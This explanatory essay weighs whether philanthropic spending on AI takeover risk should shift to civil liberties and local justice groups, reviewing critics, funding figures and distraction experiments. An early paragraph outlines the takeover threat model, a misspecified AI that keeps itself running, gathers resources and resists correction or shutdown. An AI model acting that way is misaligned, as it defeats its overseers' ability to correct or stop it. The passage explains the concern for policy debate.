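# Should money spent on AI takeover risk go to local justice and civil liberties groups instead?

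## What does the argument claim, and who makes it?

AI takeover risk is the chance that AI systems will pursue their own goals and gain lasting control over humanity's future. Foundations and wealthy technology donors fund research and policy work meant to lower that chance. Some critics argue that this work draws money, talent and attention away from people already harmed by policing, surveillance and biased automated decisions, and that these resources should go to civil rights campaigners instead.

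*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reasoning behind the fear of takeover. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine. King Midas made a similar mistake when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found he could not eat. A system with a slightly wrong goal would still have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. If it were also far more capable than its makers, it could resist their attempts to correct it or shut it down. Takeover is one existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that left no survivors would be another.

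Two schools of thought, effective altruism and longtermism, motivate much of the spending on AI takeover risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find where time and money do the most good. GiveWell, a charity evaluator with roots in the movement, became known for working out which charities save lives. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism and holds that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its strong form holds that the most important feature of our best options today is their effect on the far future. Two of its defenders, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, have written that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

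The proposed recipients are also of two kinds. Civil liberties groups defend legal rights such as privacy, due process and equal treatment, mainly through litigation, lobbying and public campaigns. One example is Britain's Open Rights Group, which campaigns and takes legal action over privacy and free expression online. Local justice organisations are community-based groups that work on local policing, bail, prisons, housing or surveillance, and are often led by people who have been through the justice system. One example is a bail fund that gets poor defendants out of the county jail before trial.

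### The main statements, 2022 to 2025

*Defective Altruism* comes closest to making the whole argument. Nathan J. Robinson published this long attack on effective altruism in September 2022, before the public alarm about AI, in Current Affairs, the socialist magazine he edits. His complaint is mostly about the careers people choose. He writes that effective altruism may divert some people from housing justice, criminal punishment reform or labour organising to stopping "an imaginary future death-robot". He describes hearing a graduate student urge a law student not to become a public defender. The graduate student reasoned that somebody else would fill the post, whereas a corporate lawyer who gave most of her salary to an anti-malaria charity would save lives that nobody else would save. This is counterfactual reasoning, which compares a choice with what would have happened otherwise, and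 Robinson plainly finds it repellent. But the anecdote is about malaria prevention, so it counts against effective altruism in general and not against work on AI.

Two months later, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out, focused on money in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She lists billionaires who had committed funds to preventing an AI apocalypse, among them Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange had just collapsed. She traces their money to university courses, think tanks and a conference workshop offering $100,000 in best-paper awards. "Research priorities follow the funding," she writes. She also argues that the same donors financed OpenAI and Anthropic in the name of safety and so set off the race to build the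 large models that now hurt marginalised people. If she is right, the spending itself did harm, regardless of any good the money might have done elsewhere. She names no civil liberties group, but her example of a better path is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that builds language technology on its own community's terms.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary writes of "diverting money and other resources from movements for liberating social change", the phrase that sounds most like a demand for reallocation. She is criticising effective altruism as a whole, which she compares with other large charitable foundations. She says longtermism itself diverts attention, rather than money, from "current misery". She builds on the institutional critique, the objection that effective altruism favours measurable single interventions and neglects the social structures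 that cause suffering. Her argument is a philosophical one about what calculation cannot capture, and she does not document any group losing a grant.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, used an open letter to ask laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments. The letter included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" In May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including the heads of the leading AI companies. Replies came within days, and most were about which issues politicians and newspapers were discussing.

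Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company that such statements distract from the displacement of workers, copyright infringement and the loss of privacy. In remarks quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she also said that waiting for a threat that endangers the most privileged too implies that threats to minoritised people "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world". This second objection is about whose danger counts, and it doesn't depend on anyone having lost money. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies the failures of AI systems already in use, was interviewed for the magazine article *Can Humanity Survive AI*, which reports that people in her field commonly regard the extinction idea as at best a waste of time and money.

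In June the editors of the journal Nature made two related complaints in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They said that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also said it lets company executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the journal that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by the computer scientist Blake Richards and three colleagues, gave a reason to think that one concern must crowd out another, which most of the others had not done. Governments pass only so many laws in a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. Even Richards and his colleagues did not want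 research on existential risk to stop, but they objected to ranking that risk with climate change and nuclear war.

Advocates most readily quote Joy Buolamwini's version from October 2023, but her claim is narrower than the quotations suggest. Buolamwini, a computer scientist, founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which uses research and art to expose harms such as the misuse of face recognition by police. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023), an extract from her book, she writes that one problem with "minimizing existing AI harms" by calling hypothetical ones more important is that it "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her objection in that sentence is to ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones. In the same passage, she says she does not oppose preventing the creation of fatal AI systems, and she recommends a ban on lethal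 autonomous weapons. Her concern is for people she calls "excoded", such as a tenant rejected by a screening algorithm, a patient denied a transplant because of a clinical formula, or a man arrested on a false match.

### What the critics ask for

Civil liberties groups have spoken for themselves in this dispute. When the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter of protest, among them Liberty, Amnesty International and Privacy International. The letter, Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, says the summit had marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most, while a few companies shaped the rules. The signatories asked for representation and an agenda that covered present harms. In 2025, the German organisation AlgorithmWatch complained explicitly about money. Müller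 and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, write that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" and that their style of calculation redirects attention and resources from concrete harms to imagined ones. The remedy they propose in their title is attention to accountability.

The full reallocation claim is a reconstruction, because none of these writers asks a funder to close a grant programme on takeover risk and give the money to a bail fund or a civil liberties litigator. It combines Robinson's list of neglected causes, Gebru's account of the donors and Buolamwini's remark about the flow of resources, then adds a recipient. The word "local" has the least support, because Robinson speaks of "grassroots social movements" and the groups that signed the Bletchley letter were mostly national or international.

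There may be a principled reason for the gap, since several of the critics distrust large private giving whatever it funds. Crary sees it as an undemocratic hold on public life, subsidised by tax exemptions, and that objection would apply equally to a billionaire who gave to prison reform. Robinson would rather tax Wall Street than advise its employees on their donations. The only recipient he proposes for effective altruists' money is his own magazine, and he says his tongue is "only partly in my cheek".

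### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues have put the popular complaint into formal shape under the name "Distraction Argument", as a plausible line of thought and not as any one critic's view. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects: it raises hype and investment, it lets executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy debate, it helps companies frame discussion around the future, and it turns legislators towards future systems. If it has those effects, it distracts from real harms today. They find the argument largely unsupported. But it is an argument about public discussion, and a reader could accept every line of it without concluding anything about where a foundation should send its next grant. An argument about grants needs more:

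1. Policing, surveillance and biased automated decisions harm people now, and civil liberties groups and local justice organisations could reduce that harm with more money.
2. Work on takeover risk reduces the money, talent or attention that those harms receive (the diversion claim).
3. An extra dollar does more good with justice groups than with work on takeover risk (the comparison claim).
4. Funders owe the resources to people wronged now, whatever a cost-benefit comparison says (the justice claim).
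5. Funders should put their money where it does the most good, unless they owe it to someone in particular.
6. So funders should move money from takeover risk to civil liberties groups and local justice organisations.

The conclusion does not depend on all of these claims. The comparison claim would be enough to support it for a funder who has no special debts, and the justice claim would be enough even if the comparison favored spending on AI takeover risk. The diversion claim, which makes up most of the published criticism, is not enough alone, because every use of money takes it from some other use, and whether that is a fault depends on which use was better or whose money it was.

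Each of the three claims can also be true without the other two. If a lawyer leaves a public defender's office for a job in AI policy, diversion has occurred, but her new work may do more good, and her old clients may have had no claim on her whole career. If a donor who would have bought a yacht instead funds a line of takeover research that leads nowhere, no justice group loses money, and he may have owed such groups nothing, but his money would have done more good at a bail fund. The justice claim holds alone if a city's police jail a man on a false face-recognition match. The city owes him compensation even if the same sum would relieve more suffering elsewhere, and even if nobody in the city has ever spent a dollar on AI safety.

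To show that takeover research diverts resources from justice groups, a critic has to show where the donor's money, the graduate's career or the legislator's time would otherwise have gone. A large budget for takeover research isn't enough to prove diversion. Diversion is also possible when both fields are growing, because justice groups might have grown faster without the competition. The answer may differ by resource, since a senator's time is scarcer than a technology billionaire's money. Gebru's observation that priorities follow funding is good evidence that money steers AI researchers, but it doesn't show whether any civil rights group had fewer resources as a result.

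Whether takeover research diverts money from local justice and civil liberties groups also matters for tactics. A donor who moves a grant from takeover research to these groups helps them, whatever he would have done otherwise. A campaigner who persuades a donor to stop funding takeover research helps them only if the donor then gives them the money, and he might spend it on himself.

The comparison claim is about marginal effects, meaning those of the next dollar rather than the average one, and it needs a common unit. Health economists often use the QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, which is one year of life in full health. Somebody would have to decide what fraction of a QALY a year of wrongful detention destroys, and whether the unit can capture the humiliation at all. On the takeover side, the usual tool is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied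 by its probability. As an illustration, if a million-dollar grant lowered the chance of everyone's death by one in a hundred million, it would save an expected 80 lives, given a population of eight billion. If the grant were a thousand times less effective, the expected figure would be less than a tenth of a life. No experiment can tell those two cases apart, so much of the dispute over the comparison is about how to act on estimates that can't be tested.

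The justice claim requires a moral argument, and no amount of data would settle it. The argument has to identify who owes what to whom, and explain why the debt falls on money meant for takeover research and not on the far larger sums that people spend on themselves. The city in the example plainly owes the man it jailed. A foundation that had no part in the arrest does not have the same obligation, unless its wealth came from the companies that built or sold such systems. This is one reason the critics focus on where the donors made their fortunes.

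### Why "future versus present" is the wrong division

A person can put AI takeover first without giving any weight to the distant future. Writers on all sides nonetheless tend to describe the dispute as one between people who care about the present and people who care about the future. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) report the division in those terms, though they call the conflict only "apparent". The description fits the philosophy that Crary attacks, which takes into account trillions of people yet unborn, but it fits badly with how soon many who fear takeover think it could happen. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said in the summer of 2025 that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over", according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). The same article describes "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which researchers imagined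 AI systems becoming all-powerful by 2027 and then wiping out humanity. Others who worry about takeover think in decades. On either timetable, most of the people in danger are already alive, including those now in overcrowded jails, and the 80 lives in the illustration above include no one yet unborn.

Critics who argue that AI takeover is too remote to prioritize have tied their case to a forecast. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms because resources were limited and general AI seemed far off. It acknowledged an industry consensus that such systems would arrive "by 2030, or sooner", but contrasted this with the view that progress had slowed and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. Events since then have made that view outdated, which weakens the advice.

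*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the day after the extinction statement, made a sharper challenge. It asked the signatories whether they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, it said, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. This tests whether people who warn of near-term extinction act as if they believe it. A company that kept building would suggest that its leaders did not believe the warning, but this would not show that the danger was unreal.

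The parties disagree more deeply about how much weight the evidence deserves. False arrests are documented in court records and have named victims, whereas the evidence for takeover risk consists of arguments, laboratory tests and expert opinion, and no takeover has occurred. Buolamwini bases her case on this difference, writing that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real".

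## How much money does each side have?

Private donors gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are sums of the estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list from a platform that makes small grants in the field. The totals are rough, because some funders publish no accounts and a dollar that passes from one fund to another can be counted twice. The list also covers more than takeover risk, including work on cyberattacks, engineered pandemics, the welfare of AI systems and AI's effects on young people. It leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety teams.

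| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

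Some of the 2026 figures are uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its safety grants by November. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, gave its $200 million target on a hiring page it has since taken down.

Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the 2025 money. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it also gave about $200 million to criminal justice reform. Most of its funds come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient reported committing $168 million to technical safety research, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher partly because it includes a second Coefficient fund, which covers catastrophic risks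 more broadly. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient's largest safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, put its 2025 giving across all causes at over $1 billion, so AI received between a third and two fifths of the total. The share for 2026 looks closer to half.

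Few people work on AI safety relative to the money available. By a rough count, about 1,100 people worked on it full time in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research and the rest in policy, advocacy and similar work. The equivalent count for 2022 was about 400. Both counts probably leave out people doing safety work at organisations that also do other things. Far fewer people decide where the money goes. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years making grants at Coefficient, guessed in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He said he had low confidence in the estimate, which took him twenty minutes.

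### Weiss-Blatt's $2.88 billion

Critics of the field often cite larger sums. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has spent years mapping the organisations that warn of AI catastrophe and their donors. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a small circle of effective altruist donors had put more than $1 billion into studying and reducing existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. In October 2026 she published a new map with a total of about $2.88 billion.

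That $2.88 billion total combines past grants, transfers and projected commitments for 2026, so it does not measure what the field has to spend in a year. Past grants add up over the years, and much of that money has already been spent. Transfers between funders can inflate the total. For example, Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants itself, and a map that counted both the gift and BlueDot's grants would count some dollars twice. Projected commitments may change before anyone pays them. The map is still useful evidence that a few donors dominate the field, which Gebru also criticised.

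The order of magnitude is reasonable for a running total. Manifund's database of AI safety funding lists about $3.5 billion in grants since 2007.

All of this money is a small share of US charitable giving. Fortune (2026) reported that bequests came to $62 billion in 2025, about a tenth of all US giving, which implies a total of around $620 billion. AI safety funding that year was less than a thousandth of that total, even if every dollar came from American donors. Bequests grew by nearly $9 billion in 2025, more than fifteen times what AI safety received.

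### Money for civil rights and for AI's present harms

Civil liberties groups are funded by membership dues, legal fees, bequests, gifts and foundation grants, so no single donor's budget approximates their total resources as Coefficient's does for AI safety. Open Society Foundations, the network George Soros founded, has pledged $300 million over five years to defend civil liberties and civil society, according to Colorlines' *Philanthropy, Get In The Pool* (2026), which is an average of $60 million a year.

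In October 2025 ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, an initiative meant to give the public more say over AI. Its members include Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) described it as an effort to reduce the influence of AI's wealthy developers. The pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

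Only part of the $500 million is likely to reach civil liberties work. Members need to fund only one of the five areas the MacArthur Foundation listed: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, or security. A grant to protect artists' copyright would count. Members' own grants in these areas would also count, alongside a pooled fund, so it is hard for an outsider to tell how much of the money is new.

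The pooled fund made its first grants on 12 May 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). The Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each. They include the AI Now Institute, whose Amba Kak criticised the industry's open letters in 2023; the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded; the Council on Foreign Relations; and the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists. The Center for Democracy and Technology, also on the list, received its grant explicitly for civil rights and civil liberties. Another $3 million went to a programme that will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how their communities use AI. None of the grant descriptions mentions police, prisons or bail.

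Smaller groups may fare better with the remaining $10 million announced, which the fund set aside for an open call. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* promised priority for organisations "led by and accountable to" the communities that AI affects most. Even if local justice groups won the full $10 million, they would receive one sixteenth as much as Coefficient granted to Resolution.

Foundations reach small groups unevenly. Colorlines, which the racial justice organisation Race Forward publishes, cites a 2026 study by the nonprofit data service Candid and ABFE, a network for Black communities in philanthropy. In a typical year between 2016 and 2023, half of the Black-led nonprofits in the study received a foundation grant, compared with 70 per cent of white-led ones. Among small Black-led organisations, three in ten did. The study covers nonprofits of many kinds, and those without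 a grant may not have applied for one. Still, it suggests that the surge in donations after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 left most small organisations no better off. The money went to a fairly small number of large organisations, and the surge was already receding by 2023.

Colorlines reports that direct federal grants to ordinary charities also fell, by nearly 38 per cent between comparable eight-month periods in 2024 and 2025. AI safety donors did not cause that drop, and they are currently too small to replace the lost money across the charitable sector.

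### The expected wave of AI wealth

Berger told the journalist Ben Smith, in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), that AI fortunes could add something like $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He was working from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that public listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of those assets each year, they would give $37 billion a year.

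The estimate covers giving to every cause, including malaria nets, universities and opera houses, and nobody has promised to spend at that rate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stressed that it was a modelled projection that depended on both companies listing their shares.

It is also uncertain how much of the money will pass through Coefficient, although Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger told Smith in September 2026 that he had "basically no idea" what the future would bring, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals.

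Coefficient is still preparing for an increase in funding. It says this is one reason it is expanding its grantees now, since organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well.

### What a full transfer would do

If donors moved all of 2025's $566 million in AI safety funding to justice groups, the increase in each group's income would depend on how much it already had and how many groups shared the money. The best-known national groups include the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which litigates for racial equality, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends rights online. The table uses a combined income of $500 million a year for national groups like these, then $1 billion to show how much the result depends on that assumption. For local organisations, it uses an income of $400,000 each. These incomes are round-number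 assumptions, not figures from any group's accounts.

| Recipients | Assumed combined income | Rise from the 2025 money | Rise from the money expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National groups | $500 million | 113% | 370% |
| National groups, higher assumption | $1 billion | 57% | 185% |
| 1,000 local groups | $400 million | 142% | 463% |
| 100 local groups | $40 million | 1,415% | 4,625% |

A transfer would therefore change the national groups' finances substantially, and might double their income for a year. Split among a hundred local groups, the money would overwhelm them, giving an organisation used to running on $400,000 another $5.7 million. These figures overstate how much takeover work could contribute, because some of the $566 million pays for other kinds of AI safety.

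The known pledges allow a comparison without any assumption about incomes. Open Society's and Humanity AI's commitments together average $160 million a year. AI safety money was about three and a half times that in 2025, and would be more than eleven times that in 2026.

Just five per cent of the 2025 AI safety money, or $28 million, would give each of the hundred local groups about $283,000 and raise their income by about 70 per cent. AI safety donors could have given that much in 2025 and still increased their own field's funding severalfold in 2026.

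### Neglect, and room for more money

Effective altruists give weight to neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. They reason that early donors fund the best opportunities, so the next dollar achieves less in a crowded field. When Smith asked why Coefficient did not invest more in American democracy, Berger said that the country matters a great deal and Coefficient does spend on it, but the problem is "not as neglected" as others abroad that have less support from civil society. The same answer would apply to a large national civil liberties group.

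The argument that AI safety is neglected is weaker than it used to be. A common simplification is that each doubling of a field's funding buys the same amount of progress, so the next dollar does half as much good when spending doubles. On that assumption, Coefficient's growth from $168 million to $1 billion a year would cut the value of its next safety dollar to about a sixth of what it was in 2024. Coefficient would reply that the opportunities have grown too, since today's AI agents give researchers far more to study, which the simple model leaves out. That is a fair reply, but donors who still call the field neglected now have to rely more on the size of the danger and less on the size of the budget. Budget figures can't settle the disagreement between people who think takeover could kill billions, and so find $1.85 billion far too little, and people who think the danger is imaginary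 and so find any spending wasteful.

Whether a problem is neglected also depends more on the total help available than on any one group's budget. A bail fund with a tiny budget may work in a city where a large public defender's office already does much of the same job, or it may be the only help available in its county. The grant figures for small Black-led groups suggest that local work is more likely to be neglected than national work, and critics of the reallocation argument had said least about its "local" part. But the figures don't show which groups would use the money well.

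A small group may also struggle to use a large sum. If its income rises fifteenfold, it has to hire staff and managers and find office space within a few months, then lay people off if the donor leaves. The giving that followed 2020 had begun to decline within three years. Steady grants over several years would suit most such groups better than one very large gift, and someone would have to choose among hundreds of groups. Colorlines defends the networks and intermediaries that could make those choices, and complains that funders dismiss them as overhead.

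AI safety has a similar difficulty. Hazell writes that at Coefficient he regularly saw plausible proposals rejected or delayed because there were too few people to assess them, and he worried that the field would fail to spend all the money available over the next few years. Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time. If some safety money would otherwise go unspent for a year, moving it to a well-chosen justice group would take little away from takeover research in the meantime.

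Small AI safety projects can be short of money even while the largest funder, Coefficient, is short of staff. A recent open round on grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, distributed $1 million among 33 projects. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. A transfer that took money from such projects would do more damage than one that drew on Coefficient's unspent funds.

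Existing budgets would matter less if AI wealth added the projected $40 billion a year to philanthropy. The 2025 AI safety budget equals 1.4 per cent of that sum, so justice groups could gain as much from a small share of the new giving as from taking that whole budget, which covers takeover research and other AI safety work.

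## Does work on takeover risk take resources away from civil rights work?

AI safety's growth has left civil rights groups with less money, people or attention only if both draw on the same supply and that supply grew by less than AI safety took. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes two ways that AI safety's growth could affect AI ethics, the usual name for work on present harms such as bias and lost privacy. If the resources for all work on AI's effects on society are fixed, AI ethics loses whatever AI safety gains. But publicity for AI safety may convince people that all of this work matters, and AI ethics may benefit from the new interest.

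Suppose takeover research gains ten units of funding. If that raises the combined funding for takeover research and AI ethics by four units, AI ethics loses six. If the combined funding rises by thirteen, AI ethics gains three. Häggström, who has worked mostly on AI safety, thinks only data can settle which of these happens.

Some resources can grow more easily than others, so whether work on takeover risk takes them away from civil rights work needs separate evidence for donors' money, researchers' careers, public attention and legislative time.

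Defenders of takeover research often reply that, by the critics' logic, every problem distracts from every other, so climate change would distract from obesity and obesity from political violence. This is a good answer to critics who say only that attention is finite, but not to those who can name a specific resource that both causes use. Obesity researchers and climate scientists seldom need the same committee's time, whereas two AI bills might reach the same committee in the same month. Critics can also reasonably complain about priorities. If a government spent billions rescuing one astronaut from Mars while neglecting cheaper ways to save lives, its citizens could fairly object that the money did too little good. But that objection is the comparison claim, which needs its own defence.

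### Public attention

Richards and his colleagues gave the critics' most developed account of how distraction might work. Besides the limits on laws, research time and funding, they point out that people take cues from one another about what to notice, so public attention gathers around a few subjects. They also argue that putting extinction first may weaken work on known harms, but that putting known harms first does not weaken protection against extinction, because defences against today's manipulation and military misuse of AI would also block some routes to catastrophe.

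If warnings of extinction distract the public from AI's present harms, people who read them should become less worried about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced each sample for ideology and gender.

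Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

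Participants then rated statements about AI. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. "Likelihood" meant the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be. The table gives the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they tested many hypotheses.

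| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
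| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but didn't consistently reduce any measure of concern about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

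The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 did not recur in Study 3, which was larger. The drop narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, but a critic could still cite it in support of the distraction argument. It would mean that people who had just read about extinction thought bias and job losses mattered a little less by comparison. The published figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. The studies did differ in that participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated them all.

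The main weakness is that ratings don't force people to choose. Someone can give both extinction and bias nine out of ten, but an editor has to decide which goes on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. A better test might give people a fixed sum to divide among charities after they read the headlines. The experiments also measured individuals' opinions straight after a brief exposure, which may differ from the effect of three years of news, and they did not measure effects on budgets or laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, accepts that the result counts against simple distraction of individuals, but treats the effects on institutions, funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

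Häggström cites another experiment, a 2023 study by Friedrich, in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling AI ethics problems.

In December 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself nearer the existential-risk camp, used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to test whether interest in existential risk had reduced interest in present harms. This was an early attempt to study the question outside the laboratory. News about AI could raise interest in both, so he controlled for general interest in AI. His model treated any remaining link between the two as an effect of interest in existential risk, which is valid only if no unmeasured factor affects both.

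Grunewald measured the effects in standard deviations, which reflect how much each series normally varies. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 0.49) and interest in copyright fell by 0.3 (0.10 to 0.44). Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, and searches for Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI hype, rose by 0.4. He could not distinguish the effect from zero for the other ten of his fourteen topics.

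Grunewald calls this weak evidence and says the causal model is not accurate. Copyright is a poor measure too, since most copyright disputes have nothing to do with AI. Counting searches for campaigners is also a problem, because reporters covering the extinction warnings in 2023 often called Bender or Meredith Whittaker for the opposing view. Grunewald found that several such critics gained Twitter followers faster during that period, with sudden jumps for Whittaker and Bender. Some of those new followers may have been interested mainly in the dispute and learned little about tenants or defendants.

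More recent studies of the news do not suggest that coverage of takeover has displaced coverage of everyday harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared press coverage with academic papers on AI risk and found that the press focused more on tangible effects on society, such as misinformation, malicious use and economic or environmental damage. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites an OECD analysis that found growing coverage of deepfakes, child safety, cyberattacks, fraud and disruption to jobs. Policing is not on that list, and arrests based on false face-recognition matches may well be getting less coverage, but stories about deepfakes and chatbots are as likely to be displacing them as stories about takeover.

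The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic, has changed his mind. In 2023 Techdirt quoted his complaint that such warnings had been "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he wrote that he had thought for over a year that he was wrong about distraction. He said he no longer believed in either of two separate effects, one on individual opinion and the other on the coalitions that shape policy.

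### How companies and politicians use the warnings

In a March 2024 blog post, as Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that technology companies talk about existential risk to present themselves as careful about safety, which takes pressure off them over the harms they already cause. He also argued that politicians use the same talk to cover their failure to deal with those harms. Opinion surveys cannot test this argument, because the distraction would take place in meetings between ministers and executives, and voters could stay as worried about bias as ever. Crary (2026) makes a similar charge, calling longtermism the main ideological tool that big AI companies use to launder their reputations through philanthropy.

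For each of the four effects in their version of the Distraction Argument, Swoboda and his colleagues asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

They agree that investment rose sharply. Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise, and think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms.

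They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates and that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms. They attribute the executives' prominence to their companies' existing wealth and power, and note that tobacco and energy executives gained influence while playing down the dangers of their products. Academics, politicians and civil society figures, as well as executives, signed the 2023 extinction statement.

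They find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. Google's chief executive, for instance, called biased output from its image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They add that steering discussion this way would be risky for companies, since frightening the public about AI invites more regulation now. They concede that abstract talk about future systems could distract people if it explicitly played down current harms.

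Their fourth test concerns legislators. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and his colleagues think this contradicts the idea that fear of extinction sets the legislative agenda.

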